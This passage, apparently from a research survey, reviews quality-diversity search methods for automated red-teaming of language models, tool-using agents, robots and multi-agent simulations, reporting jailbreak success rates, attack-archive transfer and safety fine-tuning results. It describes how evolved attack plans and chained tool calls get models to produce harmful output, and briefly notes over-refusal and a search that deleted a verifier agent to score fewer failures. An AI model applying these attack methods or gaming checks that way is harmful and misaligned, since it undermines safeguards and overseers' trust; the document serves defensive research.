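|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| Mean ASR | 72.1% | 44.0% |

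EvoFlint led on every target, but the methods didn't have equal budgets. The other methods ran in their default configurations, while EvoFlint's 450 candidates required up to 1,350 trial conversations per target. X-Teaming also finished only 94 of the 159 behaviors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 155 on GPT-5.4, and its scores cover only those. GPT-4o judged both the final results and the trials used to decide which plans to keep, so EvoFlint could adapt to that judge's mistakes.

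X-Teaming earlier reported success rates above 96% on leading models. Qiao and colleagues attribute its lower average here to newer and more robust targets. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, which is older than X-Teaming, so the configuration or attacker model may also have lowered its average.

The EvoFlint paper credits the archive for EvoFlint's lead and claims that the distance rule prevents mode collapse, but it doesn't test either claim separately. EvoFlint also revises plans after reading full transcripts, combines phases from two plans, and shares lessons about the target across the population. Its starting plans imitate published attacks, including two of the methods it is compared with. No experiment removes any of these parts, so the 28-point lead could come from any of them.

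The paper also promises an analysis of whether the conversations differ in wording and structure. The results include the number of strategies and some of their names, but no diversity score. Distinct names are weak evidence of diversity, especially because EvoFlint measures distance only within a cell, so the same approach can appear in all six cells. Two of the six example strategies, from different risk categories, present the request as routine professional work.

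### Species instead of cells

ToxSearch-S also drops the risk categories and instead groups prompts into species, which are sets of similar prompts that share a limited number of places. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added species to their earlier ToxSearch, which evolves a single population of prompts. A prompt's fitness is the toxicity score that Perspective, a Google classifier, gives the target's reply, reduced by 15% if the reply is a refusal.

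The distance between two prompts $u$ and $v$ combines their text with the replies they produce:

$$d(u,v) = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1 - e_u^{\top} e_v}{2} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{\lVert s_u - s_v \rVert}{\sqrt{8}}$$

Here $e_u$ and $e_v$ are embeddings of the prompts, scaled to length 1, and $s_u$ and $s_v$ are lists of eight Perspective scores for the replies. Both terms range from 0 to 1. Two prompts with similar wording can therefore be some distance apart if their replies are harmful in different ways.

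Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the full procedure:

1. Compare each new prompt with the leader of every species, which is its fittest member. If the nearest leader is closer than 0.25, the prompt joins that species, and it becomes the leader if it is fitter.
2. Put any other prompt in a reserve pool. Search the pool regularly for groups of at least five prompts close to a common leader, and make each group a new species.
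3. Merge two species if their leaders are closer than 0.25, and keep the fitter leader.
4. If a species has more than 25 members, remove the least fit. Return members that are too far from the current leader to the reserve pool.
5. Stop drawing parents from a species that has gone seven generations without improving.

Replacement thus happens within a species, as it does within a cell. Unlike a cell, a species can move. When a fitter prompt becomes the leader, the species' region shifts to surround it, and prompts that used to belong may fall outside. The third step remains untested because no species merged in any of the distributed study's 21 runs.

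In the first study, Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch with and without species, five times each for 50 generations, using Llama 3.1 8B as both mutator and target. Peak toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median of the ten most toxic results was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile was almost the same (0.30 with species and 0.31 without), so the advantage was limited to the rare, most toxic results.

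They also report that species increased topic diversity. A topic model sorted the prompts by subject, and they calculated the effective number of topics:

$$N_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of prompts on topic $t$. Four equally common topics give a value of 4, and the value falls toward 1 as one topic becomes dominant. Shelar and Desell plot higher values for ToxSearch-S but don't list them. They ran both versions for the same number of generations, but one version may still have tried more prompts, which would give it more chances to find extreme cases and unusual topics.

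The distributed study is a better test because it compares the methods after 1,000 evaluations each, with seven runs per method. Median peak toxicity was slightly lower with species than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, the two versions also did not differ significantly in average embedding distance or number of clusters. The earlier advantage over plain ToxSearch did not reappear, though seven runs may be too few to detect a real difference.

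Shelar and Desell included RainbowPlus with its usual grid in the same test. The average distance among the top 50 prompts was greater in every RainbowPlus run than in any run of the other two methods. The fixed grid therefore did better on this measure than species formed during the search, perhaps partly because RainbowPlus rewrites whole sentences more freely, as Shelar and Desell suggest. ToxSearch-S had more clusters than RainbowPlus, which they interpret as more distinct local kinds of behavior. But their clustering method needs at least three prompts close together to form a cluster, so 50 prompts that were all far apart would have no clusters, and a higher count can reflect more repetition.

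### What the similarity measure decides

The designer still chooses what counts as similar, even without listing the species in advance. An embedding with a threshold is also a descriptor, but it is harder to interpret than a grid. A tester can see that a grid separates role play from slang and doesn't separate prompts by the user's intent, whereas the embedding in ToxSearch-S is a list of 384 unlabeled numbers.

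How prompts are grouped depends on the weights in the distance formula. Shelar and Desell grouped the same 100 starting prompts using six different settings of these weights.

| Weight of the prompt's text | Weight of the reply's scores | Species | Prompts left in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 12 |
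| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

The same prompts formed anywhere from zero to ten species. Searches that split the computing work across four parallel processes also ended with significantly more species than searches that used one, without a reliable gain in toxicity. The number of species is therefore not a reliable count of the target's weaknesses.

In their later study of incremental speciation, Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity and two grouping rules. One measure is the distance between embeddings, and the other is a model's estimate of whether two prompts logically imply each other. Either measure can be used with the leader rule or with a rule that groups prompts through chains of neighbors. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, prompt B is 0.08 from both A and C, and A and C are 0.15 apart. In the simplest version of the chain rule, all three belong to one species, although A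 and C are too far apart to be neighbors. Under the leader rule, C could not join a species led by A.

They first grouped a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, then ran each combination as a search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Fitness in these searches was the illicit-content score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The last column gives the median across runs of the average score for the 50 best prompts.

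| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species in the fixed collection | Median species after a search | Fitness of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | leader | 356 | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | chain | 167 | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | leader | 463 | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | chain | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | none | none | none | 0.60 |

Weak links between topics caused the collapse to ten species. With implication and the chain rule, 96% of the grouped prompts belonged to one species, and about 81% were off topic for their species. With embeddings and the chain rule, fewer than 2% were off topic. The threshold had as much effect. With the same embeddings and chain rule, the collection had 237 species at a threshold of 0.05, 167 at 0.10, 20 at 0.20 and one at 0.30.

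All four versions with species had a higher median fitness than the search without them. However, results varied widely between runs, and the reported confidence intervals, which both include zero, compare only the two grouping rules with each other. One version tied for the highest fitness despite ending with two species, so the species themselves may not explain the gain. The 50 best prompts became less varied over time in every version.

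Species did affect which topics survived among the strongest prompts. With embeddings and the chain rule, 21 species had a best score above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication and the chain rule, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to one starting prompt about a cyberattack. This is the best evidence in these studies that a good similarity measure preserves variety. However, the topic labels come from the 50 starting prompts, so the count mainly shows how many of the original topics still had strong prompts at the end and provides little evidence of whether the search found new kinds of attack.

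### Axes from data and from language models

Descriptors can also come from the solutions' own behavior. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's AutoQD summarizes the states each controller visits and the actions it takes as a list of numbers, so that controllers with similar behavior have similar lists. It then uses the few directions in which the lists vary most as axes.

The designer still chooses what to record and how many axes to keep. The directions with the most variation also may not be the ones that matter, as AutoQD's emphasis on the feet suggests. If a collection of attacks differed mostly in length, a similar method would probably make length its main axis, even if the user's intent mattered more for safety.

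A language model could also propose the descriptors. For a robot arm, one set might describe how the arm grips an object and another the path it takes. For attacks, one set might combine the user's intent with the kind of harm, and another the length of the conversation with the style of persuasion. These axes have names that a tester can check, but the model may propose mostly familiar distinctions, just as a mutator tends to produce familiar rewrites.

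Using several sets of axes at once, each with its own archive, requires far fewer cells than combining all the axes in one grid. Three grids with two axes each and ten bins per axis have 300 cells in total, while one grid with all six axes has a million. A single evaluation can also update all three archives. However, separate archives have no cells for combinations of axes from different sets. If intent is an axis in one grid and conversation length in another, a failure that occurs only when a well-meaning user talks to the target for a long time has no cell of its own, and more severe failures may keep it out of both grids.

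## From single prompts to simulations of many agents

To find failures that develop over many steps or among several agents, a search has to store scenarios instead of prompts. A scenario for a group of simulated agents specifies each agent's role, instructions and starting resources, which agents can communicate, and scheduled events, such as the loss of a supplier at step 40. The steps of MAP-Elites stay the same, but evaluating a candidate becomes much harder.

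Almost any text is a valid prompt, but a scenario may not run. It can name an agent that doesn't exist or set an impossible task. The search has to repair or reject such candidates, because the target's inability to complete an impossible task can look like a severe failure.

Runs are also long and partly random. Each message becomes input for other agents, so small early differences can grow. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, argues that minor fluctuations in conversation can abruptly shift a whole network of agents, though it relies partly on exploratory findings that still need replication. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a scenario. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) suggests that the amount of checking should depend on the claim, how open-ended the simulation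 is, and the stakes.

A group of agents may also fail even though no single agent does. If twenty trading agents each sell when the price falls, each follows a defensible rule, but together they can cause a crash. A judge who reads each agent's messages separately might find nothing wrong, so fitness has to depend on what happens to the group.

Descriptors can come from the scenario or from the run. The number of agents is known in advance, so a mutator can write a scenario for a chosen cell and a program can check the result exactly. The number of agents harmed is more informative about the failure, but it varies between runs and can't be measured until the simulation ends. Rainbow Teaming's practice of choosing the cell first and trusting the label doesn't work for descriptors that come from the run.

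### Starting positions in simulated football

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. It uses MAP-Elites to search for scenarios where a trained team of agents plays badly. According to Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, MADRID directly inspired Rainbow Teaming. MADRID does not use a language model; it represents scenarios as lists of numbers and mutates them by adding random noise.

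The target was TiZero, a system that had trained for 45 days to play an 11-a-side football simulation. Ten agents each control one player, and the game controls the goalkeeper. A scenario consists of the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball, given as 42 numbers. Play lasts for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, or until either side scores.

Fitness is regret, which measures how much better another policy (a set of rules for choosing actions) does from the same start:

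$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting position, $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the other policy, called the reference. $V^{\theta}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores, −1 if team $B$ scores and 0 if nobody does. The search averages regret over four repeats. If the reference scores against TiZero in three of the four, and neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the estimate is 0.75. A start from which no team could score has zero regret, so failing to score from it doesn't count as bad play.

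Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 references, consisting of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. They divided the field into 160 cells by ball position and kept a separate set of cells for each reference, for 8,160 cells in all. The search used a variant of MAP-Elites that adapts its random changes to what has worked. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

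In about 90% of the starts the search found, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. References scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. On random starts, by contrast, TiZero was slightly better than the references on average. Starts with high regret occurred all over the field.

A control kept the archive but filled it with new random starts instead of mutated ones. It matched the search that used mutation at first and then fell behind, as the control without stepping stones did in the Rainbow Teaming experiments. The benefit of building on stored solutions therefore doesn't depend on a language model, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid either.

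The researchers then watched the starts with the highest regret and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and tried to score from narrow angles. Its players sprinted all the time, which spoiled their shots and made them poor at stopping slow-moving opponents. Another mistake was more collective than individual. In several cases, the whole team ran back to defend its goal while the ball was near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker without support.

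The archive did not sort these weaknesses by type, because its axes record only where play began and which reference did better. The same mistake can fill many cells, and two different mistakes can compete for one cell if the ball starts in the same place. People had to watch the play to tell the mistakes apart.

The references also limit what the search can find. If every reference makes the same mistake as TiZero, regret is zero and the search misses the mistake. Using different kinds of reference probably helped. For example, the simple bots consistently passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero tended not to do.

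*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains how this idea carries over to prompts. Every adversarial prompt has a safe response, such as a refusal, so a tester can judge how far the target's reply departs from it. A group of agents that negotiate or share resources rarely has such an obvious best outcome, so a tester may need a reference group, as MADRID did.

### Changing a robot's surroundings

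Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, search for surroundings in which a robot fails. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Only one robot acts at a time, but the study directly addresses broken scenarios and random runs.

Each scenario is a list of 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colors of the table and reflections. An optimizer called CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution toward the candidates that work best. No language model mutates the scenarios, and the written instruction never changes.

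A mutation can change the scene so that it no longer matches the instruction. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, moving the plate may leave no bowl beside it. A separate program then moves the objects just enough to make the scene match the instruction again, and the search subtracts a penalty for the size of the correction.

A candidate's fitness is the share of four runs in which the robot fails, or 0 if it fails all four. Zhao and colleagues want difficult but possible tasks, partly because they later train the robot on its successful runs. But a robot with a true failure rate of 80% in some environment would fail all four runs 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), so the search rejects many of the hardest environments in which the robot can still succeed.

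Some rule of this kind is still necessary. When the researchers drew all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges, no environment produced both successes and failures for one of the three target models, because nearly all the scenarios were too hard for it.

The search derives its descriptors from the target model's internal activations just before its first action, compressed to two numbers that keep about half of the variation. Two environments count as different if they produce different activations at that point. The grid has 10,000 cells, but the budget of 3,200 runs covers only 800 environments, so at least 92% of the cells stay empty. With so few cells filled, competition within cells can't matter much, and the search mainly favors environments that land in empty cells.

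The main control used the same optimizer but rewarded only failure. It found about as many difficult but possible environments as the full method on two of the three models, and fewer on the third. Its environments were also more alike on all three models, as measured with an image model that the search had not used.

This is one of the cleaner tests of explicit axes, because the compared methods used the same optimizer and number of runs, and the measure of variety doesn't depend on the grid. Some of the gain may still come from stepping stones, since the full method restarts from a stored environment when it gets stuck. The test also covers only repetition caused by the pressure to reuse what succeeds. Random numbers aren't biased toward certain phrases or plots as a language model is, so the test can't show whether a grid overcomes that bias.

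The failures persisted in environments set aside for testing. The three original models succeeded in 38% to 55% of trials there, compared with 96% to 98% on the standard tasks. Training on the successful runs raised average success across four sets of tests from 52% to 56% for one model, from 61% to 79% for another and from 67% to 81% for the third. It also lowered success on the standard tasks by 2 to 7 percentage points.

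### Programs that fight one another

In football and robotics, the search changed the starting conditions and kept the target fixed. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead evolves the competitors, which are short programs written by a language model for the game Core War. In Core War, several programs share one computer memory, and the last one running wins. Because instructions and data occupy the same memory, a program can overwrite its opponents or itself. Each round evolves a program against all the programs from earlier rounds.

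Programs from independent runs became more robust in general and converged in behavior. Gurkan and colleagues point out that this happened even though the runs began from diverse programs and each had an archive meant to preserve diversity.

This could be due to selection, if only a few strategies beat a wide range of opponents, or to the language model's biases. Repeating the experiment with random mutation would help separate the two.

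A program that beats one unusual opponent but loses to all the others has low fitness in this contest. Such a specialist could still be valuable in an archive of failures, because it exposes a weakness that the generalists may miss.

### Listing combinations before writing scenarios

Two test generators for tool-using agents separate choosing what to test from writing the test. Neither keeps an archive of elites, but both use explicit lists or links to stop a language model from repeating scenarios.

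*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with the agent's tools and a broad risk, such as leaking private information. A language model lists six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and writes five tests for each. The prompt for each test includes any earlier tests for the same outcome and instructs the model to use a different sequence of tools or source of attack. Later rewriting makes a test more persuasive but must keep the same outcome and sequence of tools.

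They compared three ways of producing 30 tests for each agent and risk category. Writing all 30 independently gave an average of 15.6 different tool sequences. Listing the outcomes first raised this to 18.3. Also letting the model read earlier tests raised it to 28.4, so nearly every test had its own sequence. Showing the model its earlier tests therefore helped much more than the list did. A different sequence may not reveal a different failure, since swapping one tool for a similar one counts as a new sequence.

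*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less control over which tools to combine. It simulates 30 online services with 914 tools. For each tool, a model records what the tool requires to run, what it changes, and what harm it could cause. For example, a tool that shares documents requires an existing document, so a link runs from the tool that creates documents to the tool that shares them.

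The resulting network has 29,367 links, or about 3.5% of all possible ones. To design a test, a program picks a tool that could cause a given harm and follows links backward at random. A language model then writes a scenario to fit the path, with a starting state and a user request. The request must be harmless, and the agent under test must be able to fulfill it safely.

The system uses the results of each test to design later ones. If a scenario causes harm, the system creates variations by replacing tools that weren't essential to the harm with neighboring ones in the network. If the agent gets stuck, the system corrects its record of what the blocking tool needs and rebuilds the earlier steps. These repaired paths caused harm 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for variations on successful paths and 18.0% for new random paths.

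Jung and colleagues compared this method with STAC, which chains individually harmless tool calls, and TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed. The table gives averages across the four models.

| Method | Harmful scenarios | Share of all tools used | Share of tool use from the ten most common tools | Tool calls per run |
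|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% | 24.3% | 23.2 |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% | 43.2% | 7.8 |
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% | 48.9% | 3.3 |

X-AgentRed used three times as many different tools as STAC, but its runs also had three times as many tool calls, which must explain some of the wider coverage. Coverage usually grows more slowly than the number of calls, because later calls repeat earlier tools, so the network probably contributed too.

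Jung and colleagues warn that these figures measure the structure of the tests, not the number of distinct causes of failure. The successful X-AgentRed scenarios followed 190 different planned paths out of 192, yet many could exploit the same weakness. With all three methods, successful runs also overlapped little in the tools they used. Each configuration was run only once. Counting a scenario as harmful when either judge labeled it harmful would have raised X-AgentRed's rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

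Both generators test one agent at a time. Zhou and colleagues list the risks of multi-agent systems as a gap in their work. X-AgentRed includes poor coordination between agents as a possible cause of harm, but its target is a single personal assistant.

### Searches on groups of language-model agents

Two searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that uses a language model to mutate scenarios for groups of language-model agents in a QD search. The searches did not cover news or the wider web, so such a study may exist. *T-MAP* (2026) is the closest match, though it evolves prompts rather than scenarios. It uses MAP-Elites to find attacks on tool-using agents, and uses the record of an agent's tool calls to guide each mutation. It reports more diverse attacks than its comparison methods in five sandboxed environments.

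Researchers have also evolved groups of agents for other purposes. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses evolutionary search with language models to look for rules of behavior that help agents cooperate, a use it describes as unexplored. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) evolves a team of language-model agents to make it more reliable. A team's fitness is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of failures an automatic annotator finds, so a team with three failures scores 0.25.

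One version of that search could change the number and types of agents. It removed the agent that verified the team's work, because a team without a verifier can't have verification failures. A search for failures could instead create spurious ones, for example by removing every seller from a market and counting the lack of trade as a collapse. The tester therefore has to decide which parts of a scenario the mutator may change.

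### An illustration with a market of 20 agents

The following example is invented, but it shows what such a search would involve. Ten buyers and ten sellers, each run by a language model, trade for 100 steps. The scenario fixes what each item costs its seller and what it is worth to each buyer, so a program can calculate the largest possible gain from trade, $W^*$. Fitness is lost welfare, the share of that gain which the agents fail to achieve:

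$$f = 1 - \frac{W}{W^*}$$

Here $W$ is the gain they actually achieve. A scenario with few goods for sale doesn't score highly for that reason alone, because $W^*$ is then small too. Unlike in football, the best outcome is known, so the search doesn't need a reference team.

Both descriptors are measured from the run. One is the share of agents affected, those earning less than half of what they earn in an undisturbed market. The other is the number of steps until the market fails, which happens when gains over the previous ten steps first fall below half of what was possible. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells, each covering a range of two agents and ten steps. A run in which the market never fails is left out of the archive.

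In the parent scenario, a seller announces a delay at step 40, and only the four agents connected to that seller receive the message. Typically, four agents suffer, the failure begins at step 64, and the market loses 12% of its welfare. The mutator, which may change only the communication network, puts the announcement on a board that all 20 agents read. A program confirms that the agents, goods and money are unchanged and that every event refers to an existing agent. The search then runs the child scenario five times.

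| Run | Agents affected | Step of failure | Lost welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 11 | 49 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 66 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 12 | 45 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 13 | 48 | 0.42 |

In four of the runs, buyers who read about the delay hurry to buy, and the price rises, which alarms the other buyers. In the third run, the early buyers happen to wait, and the panic never starts.

The child's cell depends on how the search combines these runs. On average, about 10 agents suffer and the failure begins at step 51, so using the mean would put the child in the cell for 9 to 10 agents and steps 51 to 60, where none of the five runs fell. The medians, 12 agents and step 48, put it in the cell where three of the five runs fell, so the median is the better choice here.

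The child's median lost welfare is 0.41. If the elite in its cell has a fitness of 0.30, the child replaces it. The parent, which was a stepping stone to this faster and wider failure, keeps its own cell.

A tester could check whether a single agent caused the collapse by replacing each of the 20 agents, one at a time, with a simple rule-based trader and running the market five times after each replacement. If no single replacement prevents the collapse, the group as a whole probably caused it. This takes 100 runs for one scenario, or 10,000 for a full archive.

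The search itself takes just as much compute. An average of 20 candidates per cell makes 2,000 candidates, and running each five times makes 10,000 runs. Running each final elite five more times, to guard against selection by luck, adds 500 runs. If every agent calls a language model once per step, a run takes 2,000 calls and the search takes 20 million. The mutator adds only about 2,000 calls, so a tester can have it write several versions of each scenario and discard the broken or repetitive ones before running any.

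The tester could also repeat a scenario only if its first run fails. If 30% of candidates fail the first time, the search needs 4,400 runs instead of 10,000. However, it would discard half of the scenarios that fail 50% of the time, and intermittent failures may be the ones that ordinary testing misses.

The two axes also leave out the cause of the failure. If some sellers secretly agreed on high prices and harmed 12 agents starting around step 48, that scenario would compete with the panic buying for the same cell. A third axis with ten types of event could separate them, but the search would then need 100,000 runs to make the same number of attempts per cell.

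## What a finished archive can be used for

Searching over prompts or simulations takes a lot of computation, so the archive's later uses matter. Published studies use archives to map a target's weaknesses, test other models, and train models to resist attacks.

### A map of the target's weaknesses

Qiao and colleagues argue that red teaming should show how a model fails, not just list successful attacks. To map each target's failures, they applied the conversation plans EvoFlint had stored for each of its six risk categories to the HarmBench behaviors in the same category and calculated the share that succeeded.

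EvoFlint's attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 35.8% of the time overall, but the rate was 0% for chemical and biological harm, 9% for illegal activity and 91% for cybercrime. The rates for GPT-5.4 varied less: 36% for illegal activity, 47% for chemical and biological harm, 85% for misinformation and 88% for cybercrime. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded at least 96% of the time in every category.

A developer who knew only the overall rate might spread new safety training evenly across categories, while Claude's profile suggests starting with cybercrime. The overall rate also depends on the mix of behaviors in the benchmark. If cybercrime had made up more of HarmBench, Claude's overall rate would have been higher, even with the same model.

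A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because the developer can rerun the stored attacks and read the replies. But the score doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the target has. *T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of an archive by applying different attack styles to the same sequence of tool calls. In that case, a developer might fix one fault and see many cells improve.

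### Reading an empty or low cell

Claude's 0% in the chemical and biological category has at least three possible explanations. The model may be robust there, the mutator may be too weak to write an effective plan, or the search may have made too few attempts. Qiao and colleagues think Claude's safety training is the most likely reason, but they acknowledge that their budget limited the search and that longer runs might find more.

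EvoFlint generated 75 candidate plans per category for each target. If 1% of the plans its mutator writes would work, 75 independent attempts would all fail 47% of the time ($0.99^{75}$). If 4% would work, they would all fail about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that this mutator seldom writes an effective plan, but weak evidence that no such plan exists. Selection can improve on independent attempts, but only if some early plans get at least partial compliance.

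Results from other targets help rule out the second explanation. The same mutator wrote chemical and biological plans that worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so it can write effective plans in this category, though perhaps none that would work on Claude.

Mitra had a similar control in Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. Every strategy succeeded against it, so faulty templates can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied. A larger search might still have succeeded against Claude, so Mitra doesn't conclude that it was secure.

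The meaning of an empty cell depends on the rule for admitting attacks. Mitra's search stores any prompt that lands in an empty cell, even if the target refuses it. The 180 cells that stayed empty are therefore not evidence about the targets, because the search never produced a prompt that landed in those cells. RainbowPlus stores only prompts that score above a threshold, so an empty cell there could mean that the target refused hundreds of attempts. A target can also look safe across the whole map because of how the judges' scores were combined, which may have happened with GPT-5-Mini in the experiments by Munshi and colleagues.

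The same caution applies to red teaming in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that failing to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, because red teams often miss faults, especially when their access or resources are limited. The outcome also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run, and which tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that red teaming is particularly difficult with multiple agents. An empty region in an archive of multi-agent scenarios is therefore even weaker evidence of safety.

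Testers can make low-scoring cells more informative by reporting the number of attempts per cell and by running the same search against a model known to be weak in those cells' categories.

### A test set for other models

Replaying an archive on another model takes a few hundred queries instead of the tens of thousands needed for a new search. Samvelyan and colleagues took three archives for each of four models and replayed them on the other three models and on GPT-4o. They generated four replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if Llama Guard labeled any reply unsafe. In the table, each row is the model the search originally attacked, and each column is the model that received the prompts.

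| Original target | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive kept about half of its original attack success rate on a new model, but the success rate on the new model ranged from 1% to 93% depending on the pair of models. Shared origins were a poor predictor of how well an archive would transfer. Vicuna was built on the base version of Llama 2, yet the prompts in its archive succeeded 3% of the time on Llama 2-chat and 93% of the time on Mistral.

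Attacks transferred much better from safer models to less safe ones than in the other direction. Archives found against the two Llama models had an average attack success rate of 72% on Mistral and Vicuna, while archives found against Mistral and Vicuna averaged 7.5% on the Llama models. This is probably because simple attacks are enough to fill an archive against a less safe model, so little pushes the search toward attacks that would also work on a safer one.

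A low attack success rate (ASR) from an archive built against a different model is poor evidence of robustness. The archive built against Mistral had an ASR of 1% on Llama 2-chat, but a search aimed at Llama 2-chat reached 95%.

The choice of archive can reverse a safety ranking. On the archive found against Llama 2-chat, Llama 3 looks safer, with an ASR of 57% compared with 95% for Llama 2-chat. On the archive found against Llama 3, Llama 2-chat looks safer, with 36% compared with 90% for Llama 3. Each model does worst on the attacks that the search selected because they worked on it. Archives from a third model avoid this bias, and Llama 2-chat is harder to attack on both of those available here. However, the ASRs on these two archives are low, so they compare the models only on fairly weak attacks.

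*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same asymmetry with evolved conversation templates. Templates evolved against a 70-billion-parameter model worked 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model, while templates from weaker models rarely worked on the strongest. Attacks evolved on an open model produced harmful content 76.7% of the time on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but only 16.2% on two Claude models. Since the search had not targeted the Claude models, the lower figure doesn't show how well they would withstand attacks adapted to them.

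Researchers can also replay an archive to compare successive versions of a model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replays archives across generations of Google's Gemma models and reports that safety did not improve steadily. It uses the same judge for the search and the replays, which keeps the scoring consistent. But if the judge wrongly scored an attack as successful during the search, it may make the same mistake when the attack is replayed on the next model.

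### Training data

Samvelyan and colleagues also used archives to make a model safer. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and three for testing. They generated safe refusals to the 1,200 training prompts using Llama 2-chat 70B with a system prompt written for the purpose, and fine-tuned the 7B model on the pairs of prompts and refusals.

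| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| ASR of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge questions answered (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
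| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

GPT-4 judged that only one of the 300 test prompts still worked. But those prompts came from the same mutator, risk categories and attack styles as the training prompts, and the search had selected them because they worked on the old model. The test shows that the model learned to refuse new attacks much like those in its training data.

The 39% is more informative because the new search could adapt. It selected attacks that worked on the retrained model, as a determined attacker would, and after 2,000 iterations it had found working attacks for 39 of the 100 cells. Training greatly reduced the number of weaknesses this search could find, but the model was much less safe than the near-zero result on the test prompts suggested.

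Even 39% may understate the model's remaining vulnerability, because the new search used the same ten attack styles as the training data, and a search with other styles might succeed more often. PAIR is a more independent check because it doesn't use the grid, but it had few successes to begin with. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would make the model more robust, though they tested only one round.

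A model can also lower its ASR by refusing too much. The scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness fell only slightly, but none of them directly measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives an example in which a model refuses to explain how to shoot a goal in football. That study also used Rainbow Teaming to generate prompts for reinforcement learning. Its archives combined 10 risk categories with 12 attack styles, and the researchers repeated the search until they had 800 prompts.

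### Use by developers

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used Rainbow Teaming to help create training examples for the safety fine-tuning of its Llama 3 models. Most of the safety data came from people, and Rainbow Teaming was one of several ways Meta produced synthetic attacks. Others included prompting a model with examples and mutating existing prompts to follow new lines of attack.

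Meta's Llama 3 report doesn't include how many prompts came from Rainbow Teaming or how much they contributed to the finished models' safety. So it is evidence that a major developer found the method worth using, but not that the method made Llama 3 safer. Meta also collected harmless prompts that resembled attacks, to teach the models not to refuse them. For testing, it relied on a separate team of human experts, who sometimes used automated conversations similar to PAIR's.

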